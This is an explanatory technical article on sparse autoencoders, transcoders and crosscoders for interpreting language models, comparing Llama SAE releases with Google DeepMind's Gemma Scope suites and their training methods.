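# Public sparse autoencoders for Llama models compared with Google's Gemma Scope

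## How sparse autoencoders and transcoders work

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split a language model's internal activity into many separate units, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that each unit matches something a person can recognise, such as Korean text or Polish surnames. In the summer of 2024, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a large set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, whose weights anyone can download. In 2024 and early 2025, three other groups published SAEs or closely related networks for Meta's Llama models: EleutherAI, a non-profit research group; OpenMOSS, a group at Fudan University; and Goodfire, an interpretability company. One account is that Gemma Scope then drew this kind of research to Gemma 2. Judging that account requires knowing what each release contains, how good it is, and what else might have pushed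 researchers towards one model or the other.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model of this type, a transformer, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which in Llama 3.1 8B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 32 of them in that model. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron"), which works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the step at layer $l$ like this, leaving out the token positions:

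$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big)$$

The sum runs over the attention heads $h$, which are parallel copies of the attention mechanism. The running vector, called the residual stream, equals the token's starting vector plus every update so far. An activation is any vector that the model computes for a token at a given point, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the output of the MLP in layer 12.

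### Superposition

The individual numbers in a language model's activations are usually hard to interpret. Inside an MLP layer, each number is the output of a neuron, and although some neurons respond to one clear thing, most don't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The residual stream is even harder to read one number at a time, because nothing in the architecture makes its individual coordinates special.

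The standard explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in a small network trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the members of each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

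Superposition depends on sparsity. When feature directions overlap, an active feature also registers as weak activity in its neighbours, but this interference is limited if features are rarely active at the same time. High dimensionality also helps, because although a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes a regime with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of active ones. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), rare features are therefore the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

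Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons have several meanings. Bricken and colleagues tried training models without superposition, and such neurons still appeared. To see why, suppose four features never occur together, each predicts a different next token, and the model has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favors the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues therefore stopped trying to build models whose neurons each have one meaning, and turned to decomposing ordinary models after training.

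### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE does that decomposition with two matrices. Given an activation $x$ of $n$ numbers, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives each latent, or unit of the SAE, a raw score, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The decoder then multiplies the direction of each remaining latent by that latent's value and adds the results to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Latent $i$'s direction is column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the columns together form the dictionary. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses "latent" for these learned units and "feature" for the concepts the language model supposedly represents. Many other papers use "feature" for both, which implicitly assumes that the learned units match those concepts.

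The dictionary has many more directions than the activation $x$ has dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of directions can add up to any given $x$. Only the requirement that few latents be active narrows the choice, and SAE designs differ mainly in how they impose this requirement.

Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, and trained on a loss with an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values:

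$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error training accepts in exchange for sparser latents. The penalty depends on the size of the latents as well as their number, so training pulls every active latent below the value that would reconstruct $x$ best, an effect known as shrinkage. Training can also lower the penalty without increasing sparsity. For example, halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the decoder's columns halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Developers commonly prevent this by fixing the length of each decoder column at one.

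TopK autoencoders are trained without a sparsity penalty. In OpenAI's paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues keep the $K$ highest scores on each token, set the rest to zero and train on reconstruction error alone. This lets the trainer choose the sparsity directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold $\theta$. A score above the threshold passes through unchanged, and a score below it becomes zero:

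$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

$H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones, and the L0 penalty counts active latents, whatever their size. A small change to a threshold usually changes nothing on a given token, so ordinary gradient descent gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. However, the average loss over many tokens does change smoothly with the threshold. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) estimate the slope of this average from the tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around $\theta$.

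A toy example shows how the rules differ. Each activation has two numbers, and four latents point right (1, 0), up (0, 1), left (−1, 0) and down (0, −1). The encoder uses the same directions and no biases, so the activation (3, 2) gets raw scores of 3, 2, −3 and −2. TopK with $K = 1$ keeps only the 3, while JumpReLU with every threshold at 1 keeps the 3 and the 2. For the smaller activation (0.4, 0.3), TopK still keeps the highest score, but JumpReLU keeps nothing. The table's ReLU row uses the latent values that minimise the L1 loss with $\lambda = 1$.

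| Rule | Active latents for (3, 2) | Reconstruction | Squared error | Active latents for (0.4, 0.3) | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | right 2.5, up 1.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | none | (0, 0) | 0.25 |
| TopK, K = 1 | right 3 | (3, 0) | 4 | right 0.4 | (0.4, 0) | 0.09 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | right 3, up 2 | (3, 2) | 0 | none | (0, 0) | 0.25 |

The ReLU row shows shrinkage, with the right latents active but each half a unit too low. TopK and JumpReLU both average one active latent per token here, but TopK must use exactly one on every token, while JumpReLU can use none, one or two as the token requires. This example exaggerates JumpReLU's advantage. On real activations from Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found its reconstructions at least as good as TopK's and often slightly better. The two rules are also similar enough that He, Shu and colleagues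 (2024), in the OpenMOSS paper *Llama Scope*, could train with TopK and swap in a threshold afterwards.

### What the measurements mean

The width of an SAE is its number of latents. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE.

Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, $\bar{x}$:

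$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means it is no better than predicting the mean. Delta LM loss is the increase in the language model's next-token prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVU at all the sites they tried in Gemma 2, but consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream. They guess, plausibly, that this is because everything later in the network depends on the residual stream, whereas one MLP's output is only a small part of it.

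Some papers report "loss recovered" instead, which rescales the result so that 0 means replacing the activation with zeros and 1 means leaving the model unchanged. This score can be misleading because zeroing the residual stream damages a model so badly that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss on this scale, but with that SAE in place GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

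None of these numbers measures whether a latent is meaningful. An SAE of unlimited width could give every possible activation its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly with an L0 of 1, yet explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight measures in *SAEBench* and found that gains in sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better results on more practical tasks.

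Widening an SAE can also split one latent into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. When Bricken et al. widened their SAE from 512 latents to 4,096, one latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode readable text. At 16,384, there were many more. There may therefore be no single answer to how many features a model has. Sometimes the extra latents look new. In a wide SAE, He et al. found a Brexit latent whose nearest match in a narrower SAE covered historical movements in general.

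Feature absorption is related to splitting but less desirable. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S but not on an arbitrary 5%, because more specific latents fire on those words instead. Training encourages this because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. Anyone who interprets the latent as "starts with S" will be wrong about one in twenty words that start with S, and won't know which ones.

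### Automated interpretation

A hundred thousand latents are too many for people to interpret by hand, so researchers use another language model to describe them. In the EleutherAI paper *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) prompt Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with 40 short passages in which a latent is active, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a description. They put the price at about $200 per million latents.

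Scoring the descriptions is harder than writing them. In the older method, simulation, a model reads the description and predicts how strongly the latent activates on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less compute. In detection, the scoring model picks out which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the latent. A description that names the right words but misses their context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection, so using both tests is more useful than using either alone.

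The tests need to include passages where the latent does not activate, because otherwise they can miss descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the older method gave the description "stop" a high score. Even a description that scores well covers only what activates a latent, not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple pattern in its inputs.

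### Transcoders

An SAE on MLP outputs takes in the MLP's output and reproduces the same vector. It can show what the layer produced on a token, and it contains nothing about how the layer produced it. A transcoder takes in the MLP's *input* and predicts its output:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

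The form is the same as an SAE's and only the target has changed, but the result can stand in for the layer. (Later variants add a direct linear path around the latents, or let one latent write to several layers.)

The gain comes when someone wants to know why a latent fired. With SAEs on either side of an MLP, the link between an earlier latent and a later one runs through thousands of neurons, and its strength changes with the input. A researcher might find that a latent for Polish surnames drives some later latent on one sentence and still not know whether it would on the next, or whether English surnames would do just as well. With transcoders, Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of latent $i$ in one layer to latent $j$ in a later layer, on the same token, is a simple product:

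$$z_i(x) \times \big(d_i \cdot e_j\big)$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is how active the earlier latent is, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $e_j$ is the later latent's encoder direction, which is its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$. The dot product depends only on the weights, so only $z_i(x)$ changes with the input. A similar formula covers contributions that attention carries over from other tokens.

Transcoder latents seem to be about as interpretable as SAE latents. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 random transcoder latents with 50 from an SAE on the MLP's inputs, both from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and judged them without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder latents and 38 of the SAE latents. The sample was small and the judges had invented transcoders, so the result doesn't show that transcoder latents are more interpretable.

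### Why training is costly, and how many layers a project needs

An encoder and a decoder each hold one weight for every pairing of a latent with a number in the activation, so an SAE has about

$$2 \times \text{width} \times \text{activation size}$$

weights, plus some biases that hardly matter. For 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B that is 2 × 131,072 × 4,096, or about 1.07 billion: an eighth of the size of the language model, to describe one point in it. He and colleagues count four places per layer worth covering, namely the residual stream, the attention output, the MLP output and a transcoder. Across 32 layers that makes 128 networks and about 137 billion weights at this width, some seventeen times as many as the model has.

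Wider SAEs also need longer training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens required for convergence grew roughly as the width to the power 0.6. Compute per token grows with width too, so doubling the width about triples the training compute. Many latents in large SAEs can also die, meaning they stop firing altogether. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, but a better initialization and an extra loss term reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE.

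An SAE trains on activations, which take up far more storage than text. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes of disk to store the activations from one site in one layer of Gemma 2 9B for 8 billion tokens. The whole project filled about 20 pebibytes (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes) and used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Few university groups could repeat that, so most researchers use SAEs that others have published.

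How much this limits them depends on the project. For steering, or changing a model's behaviour by adjusting chosen latents, a good SAE for one layer may be enough. One of Karvonen and colleagues' tests copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" at one point in the residual stream, then checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. Probing, or using latents to detect whether a concept is present, can also work with a single SAE.

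Tracing a computation, by contrast, involves many layers, because the input to a late layer is a sum of updates from every layer before it. To explain why a latent fired there, researchers have to work out how much each earlier layer contributed, then explain each important contribution the same way, back to the words of the prompt. If the published set skips layers 5 to 15, whatever those layers added remains unexplained, and any path through them can't be fully traced. Lieberum and colleagues therefore considered a set covering every layer and sublayer essential for this kind of work, whereas most earlier SAEs on modern models had covered the residual stream at one layer.

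## What Google released for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3

Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope on 31 July 2024. Lieberum and colleagues wrote in the announcement that they hoped to make Gemma 2 the best model family for open interpretability research. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, which covers the newer Gemma 3 models and changes several parts of the training recipe.

### What Gemma Scope contains

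Gemma 2 comes in three sizes, with roughly 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, and each size has a base and an instruction-tuned version. Lieberum and colleagues chose three sites in each layer. The attention site is the output of all the attention heads, joined into one vector, before the attention block's final linear map mixes them. The MLP site is the MLP's output after normalisation. The residual site is the residual stream after the MLP adds its update.

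The table numbers layers from 0, as Gemma Scope does. The widths are powers of two, so 16K means 16,384.

| Model | Widths on every layer, at all three sites | Widths on selected layers, residual stream only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B base (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K at layer 12; 1M at layers 5, 12, 19 |
| Gemma 2 9B base (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K at layer 20; 1M at layers 9, 20, 31 |
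| Gemma 2 27B base (46 layers) | none | 131K at layers 10, 22, 34 |
| Gemma 2 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | none | 16K, 131K at layers 9, 20, 31 |

These SAEs are counted as either "more than 400", the figure in DeepMind's announcement, or more than 2,000. The smaller count matches one SAE for each combination of model, layer, site and width, since the 2B and 9B models have 68 layers between them, and 68 layers with three sites and two widths make 408. But Lieberum and colleagues released several SAEs with different L0s for each combination, about five on average, and the larger count includes them all. Their figure of more than 30 million learned features seems to be based on the smaller count, since adding up the widths in the table once each gives about 34 million. They note that many of these latents probably overlap, so the number of distinct concepts is probably lower.

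Coverage is complete for the 2B and 9B base models but limited for the others. The 27B model has SAEs at three of its 46 layers, which may be enough for steering or probing but not for tracing a computation. The instruction-tuned 9B model also has SAEs at three layers, and the instruction-tuned 2B and 27B models have none of their own. This limits research on refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), which mostly concern chat models.

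Gemma Scope also includes one suite of transcoders, with 16K latents each, for every MLP in the 2B base model. It has none for the larger models, so people who later built attribution graphs with DeepMind's Gemma 2 transcoders had to use the 2B model. These graphs map how latents influence one another on a prompt.

### How DeepMind trained the SAEs

Lieberum and colleagues first ran the Gemma 2 models over text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. They discarded the activations at padding tokens and at the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and saved the rest to disk. The activations of the 2B and 9B models over 8 billion tokens account for about 17 of the project's 20 pebibytes. The 27B model, the longest training runs and some spare data make up the rest.

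The team stored the activations because it wanted to train many SAEs on them, and it calculated that storing them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Training a single SAE for the 9B model had to read more than a gibibyte of data per second to avoid waiting for the next batch, so the team built servers that read each stretch of data once and shared it among several training runs.

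They shuffled the activations in buckets of about a million, then divided them by a constant so that their average squared length was 1. Raw activations can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers. Reconstruction error grows with the square of the length while the L0 penalty stays the same, so if activations were ten times as long, the same sparsity coefficient $\lambda$ would have a hundredth of the relative weight. Normalising the activations meant the team could use the same training settings across layers and sites. Afterwards they multiplied the constant back into the weights and thresholds, so users can feed in raw activations.

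The SAEs use JumpReLU and the L0 penalty. To train the thresholds, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate the slope of the average loss with respect to latent $i$'s threshold $\theta_i$ from a batch of $N$ activations:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} \approx \frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad I_i(x)=2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

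Here $\pi_i$ is the latent's raw score and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. The function $K$ is 1 when the score lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold and 0 otherwise, so only borderline activations count. For those activations, $I_i$ estimates how much the reconstruction error would rise if the latent were dropped, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that dropping it would remove. If the average $I_i$ over borderline activations is greater than $\lambda$, the slope is positive and training lowers the threshold; if it is smaller, training raises the threshold.

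This method is a straight-through estimator: the training code uses the true jump to compute the SAE's output but substitutes a made-up slope when it computes the gradient. A wide window $\varepsilon$ biases the gradient estimate, while a narrow one makes it noisy, and Lieberum and colleagues found that the thresholds could fail to train at all if the window was too narrow. They chose 0.001 for every SAE. The L0 penalty encourages sparsity by training only the thresholds, since the encoder and decoder weights receive no gradient from it and learn only to reconstruct.

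The 16K-wide SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the 1M-wide ones on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. A 131K-wide SAE processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, which plenty of research groups could manage once or twice. The project needed much more compute because it trained more than 2,000 SAEs and had to produce the activations. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to generate the larger model's outputs that Gemma 2 9B learned from.

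### How Gemma Scope did in DeepMind's own tests

Lieberum and colleagues say that the field has no agreed measure of a good SAE. Their main test plots sparsity against fidelity for SAEs trained with a range of $\lambda$ values. They measured fidelity by delta LM loss and FVU on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Both measures varied smoothly through the layers of the 2B and 9B models, which is reassuring for anyone tracing a computation across many layers, because one badly trained layer would spoil the trace.

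Reconstruction error also varied with position in the text. In the middle layer of the 9B model, it was close to zero on the first few tokens and then rose quickly. The error for attention SAEs was almost flat after 100 tokens, while for MLP SAEs it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. For residual stream SAEs, it levelled off more slowly. Experiments on very short prompts may therefore make these SAEs look more accurate than they are on longer text.

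To study width, Lieberum and colleagues trained a ladder of SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, doubling the width at each step from 16K to 524K and matching the sparsity coefficients. Wider SAEs reconstructed better at the same L0, and their latents mostly fired less often. But a small cluster of latents that fired extremely often remained, even in the wider SAEs. The test doesn't settle whether the extra latents are new concepts or finer splits of old ones, and the team released the ladder partly so that others could find out. (The 1M-wide SAEs aren't part of it, because they used different sparsity coefficients.)

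Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the interpretability of 131K-wide JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. Gated SAEs are an earlier DeepMind design with a separate mechanism for deciding which latents are active. The comparison used 81 SAEs, spread evenly over the three types, three layers, three sites and three sparsity levels. Five people each judged one latent from every SAE, in random order, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether it mostly had a single meaning. The three types got similar ratings. With 405 judgements, or 135 per type, a large drop in interpretability from JumpReLU would probably have shown up, but a small one could easily have been missed.

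Google also ran a much larger automated test on 154 SAEs, with 1,000 latents from each. Its Gemini Flash model wrote the descriptions and tested them by simulation. The differences between SAE types were again small, and an SAE with random weights scored much worse than all of them, though clearly above zero. Gemini Flash made its predictions on the same passages it had used to write the descriptions, so a description that fitted only those passages could still have scored well.

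Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs trained on the base model also work on the chat model. They generated 1,024 replies with the instruction-tuned 9B model and reconstructed its activations with both base SAEs and SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model. The base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the others, but were noticeably worse on FVU. They guess that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features but also adds some chat-specific ones, and that missing the new ones hurts reconstruction more than next-token prediction.

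That comparison was an easier test for the base SAEs than it looks. DeepMind had trained its instruction-tuned SAEs on ordinary pretraining documents formatted as user messages in a chat, so neither set of SAEs was trained on real replies from the model. The result shows that base SAEs can nearly match this particular kind of chat SAE, but not how far they fall short of one trained on real conversations.

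The SAEs' clearest weakness was multilingual text. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on parts of the Pile, a large public collection of text from many sources. The SAEs did best on a set of mathematics exercises, perhaps because the wording is formulaic, and worst on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings in many languages. The researchers suspect the cause is their predominantly English training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. People working in other languages should check the reconstruction error before relying on these SAEs.

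At the same L0, replacing an MLP's output with a transcoder's prediction raised the loss more than replacing it with an MLP SAE's reconstruction. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 Small, a much older model. Their result is more surprising, since an SAE receives the MLP output it has to reconstruct, while a transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input. Lieberum and colleagues don't resolve the discrepancy, but they suggest that transcoders may cope less well with larger or more modern models, that JumpReLU or other training details may help SAEs more than transcoders, or that one of the two teams may have made a mistake in its code.

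### Gemma Scope 2

DeepMind had deprioritized basic SAE research by the time it released Gemma Scope 2, but the release is much larger than the original. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3 (270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters). According to the official release post, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original, and training over 1 trillion parameters.

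The technical paper *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists the contents of the release. In the table, "four layers" means the layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth.

| Type | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers | Widths | Target L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEs at three sites | all five | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| SAEs at three sites | all five | four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K; also 1M in the residual stream | 10, 50, 150 |
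| Transcoders | all five | every layer | 16K, 262K | 10, 100 |
| Transcoders | all five | four layers | 16K, 65K, 262K | 10, 50, 150 |
| Crosscoders | all five | four layers together | 65K, 262K, 524K, 1M | 50, 150 |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B | all layers together | 262K, 524K | 50, 150 |

Everything in the table exists for both the base and the instruction-tuned version of each model. This removes the most obvious limits of the original suite, which covered only three layers of the 27B model and three layers of a single chat model, and included transcoders only for the 2B model.

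The transcoders come with and without a skip connection, a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. MLPs are partly linear, and without this path a transcoder has to use latents to imitate the linear part. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, recommends the skip versions for tracing computations, with 16K latents to limit compute. For finding concepts or steering, it recommends residual-stream SAEs from the four selected layers, with 262K latents and a medium L0.

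The released files label each L0 as small, medium or large, but the published range for large varies. The team's post gives 90 to 150, while the model card, Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, gives 60 to 150. Anyone comparing these SAEs with others should look up the exact value in the configuration file.

### Setting the sparsity, and latents that fire too often

With the ordinary L0 penalty, an SAE's L0 depends on $\lambda$ in a way that the trainer can't know in advance. For the original Gemma Scope, DeepMind trained each SAE at several values of $\lambda$ and published what came out. McDougall and colleagues instead choose a target, $L_0^\star$, and penalise the squared distance from it:

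$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^\star}\big(\lVert f(x)\rVert_0 - L_0^\star\big)^2$$

Training now raises the thresholds when too many latents are active and lowers them when too few are. Dividing by $L_0^\star$ makes the penalty depend on the size of the miss relative to the target, so 20 active latents against a target of 10 incur the same penalty as 200 against a target of 100. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had already tried a similar penalty in 2024. The penalty lets trainers choose the sparsity of a JumpReLU autoencoder, which is the main convenience of TopK. It also makes it easier to compare layers and model sizes at similar L0s.

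A second change deals with latents that fire very often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had found that some JumpReLU latents fired on more than 10% of tokens and that these tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents in a 131K-wide SAE, but that could still be more than 70 latents. Seventy latents that each fire on at least a tenth of tokens add an average of at least seven active latents per token, a large share when the L0 is 50.

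Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a set of DeepMind research notes from 2025, explain how the ordinary L0 penalty allows this. Averaged over many tokens, L0 is just the sum of how often each latent fires. One latent that fires on half of all tokens therefore costs the same as fifty latents that each fire on 1%. Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the firing frequency. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires, the penalty has the form

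$$\lambda \sum_i p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra term starts to dominate. With $p_0$ at 0.1, the latent that fires half the time costs $3\lambda$, while the fifty rarer ones together cost $0.55\lambda$.

In a trial on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, this removed most high-frequency latents but made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues weren't sure it was an improvement, because the frequent latents might have a meaning that nobody has worked out yet, or the penalty might break an uninterpretable latent into several rarer ones that are no easier to interpret. McDougall and colleagues still adopted a version of the idea, adding a penalty on high-frequency latents alongside their target for L0. They report that an aggressive setting eliminates every latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens, but this doesn't resolve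 either of the earlier doubts.

### Matryoshka training

The original SAEs were also vulnerable to feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A researcher looking only at the general latent might conclude that the model didn't treat Lily as a female name.

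Matryoshka training, named after the Russian nesting dolls, makes the first latents in the dictionary do a reasonable job on their own. The trainer picks a series of increasing sizes $m$, ending with the full width, and adds up the reconstruction errors that result from using only the first $m$ latents:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruct}} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

To see why this discourages absorption, suppose the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for female names and one for Lily. An ordinary SAE can reconstruct it with two latents, or with a single Lily latent that points halfway between them. The single latent is just as accurate and reduces the sparsity penalty by one unit, so training favours it, and the general latent doesn't activate on "Lily".

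Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains the general latent but not the Lily one. If the general latent does not fire on "Lily", that dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the latent fires, the error falls to 1. With an ordinary L0 penalty, keeping it active is therefore worthwhile as long as $\lambda$ is below 1. The Lily latent, which appears only in the larger dictionaries, can specialise in what the general latent does not reconstruct.

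Bussmann and colleagues checked this on artificial data with known features, where each specific feature occurred only together with a more general parent feature. In a standard SAE, the parent's latent stopped firing whenever a specific feature's latent fired, while in the Matryoshka SAE it kept firing. On Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and slightly worse reconstruction. I think that tradeoff is good only if people want to interpret latents and not just minimise error.

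DeepMind's release post overstates the evidence when it says that the Matryoshka technique resolves certain flaws discovered in the original Gemma Scope. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the technique greatly reduces absorption and splitting on Gemma 2 2B, but concludes that it doesn't fully cure either. McDougall and colleagues themselves list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open question, and their evaluation doesn't test for absorption.

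### SAEs for chat models

Smith and colleagues began to suspect a problem with the original chat SAEs when they did poorly at helping to detect harmful requests. The SAEs' training data contained no real replies, so they might have missed features that matter mainly in conversation. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the team tried training new SAEs from scratch on chat data and training the existing ones a little further on chat data. Both methods improved detection by about the same amount, so the team recommended further training, which needs less compute.

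Gemma Scope 2 follows that advice. McDougall and colleagues had the Gemma 3 chat models answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then finetuned each base SAE on the resulting activations. This saves compute and lets researchers compare each chat SAE with the base SAE it started from to study what instruction tuning changed. That comparison would be much harder with SAEs trained separately, because their latents would be in unrelated orders.

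### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

The same feature can persist in the residual stream through many layers. Separate SAEs each learn their own copy of it, and their weights don't show which copies match. A crosscoder is an SAE that reconstructs activations from several layers at once, so one latent can represent a feature across layers. The crosscoders in Gemma Scope 2 cover the residual stream at the four selected layers. They are "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from one layer and writes only to that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from a late layer to explain an earlier one.

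Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) apply the same idea to MLPs. Each latent reads the input to one MLP and helps predict the outputs of that MLP and all later ones. The decoder therefore needs a separate block of weights for every pair of layers that a latent can connect. A model with 26 layers needs 351 blocks, compared with 26 for ordinary transcoders. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code that skips inactive latents, which keeps the computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, but the number of weights still grows with the square of the number of layers. This is probably why Google released no CLTs for models larger than 1B.

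To save more time, Google's researchers built the multi-layer networks from the finished single-layer ones. Starting with the earliest layer, they copied the first latents of each SAE, which Matryoshka training had made the most general. After picking each latent, they excluded its closest matches in later layers so that the new network wouldn't start with duplicates of the same concept. They then gradually lowered the target L0 over 50,000 steps. In one crosscoder they tracked, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their initial values, which suggests that the single-layer latents were a good starting point.

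### How Gemma Scope 2 did in DeepMind's own tests

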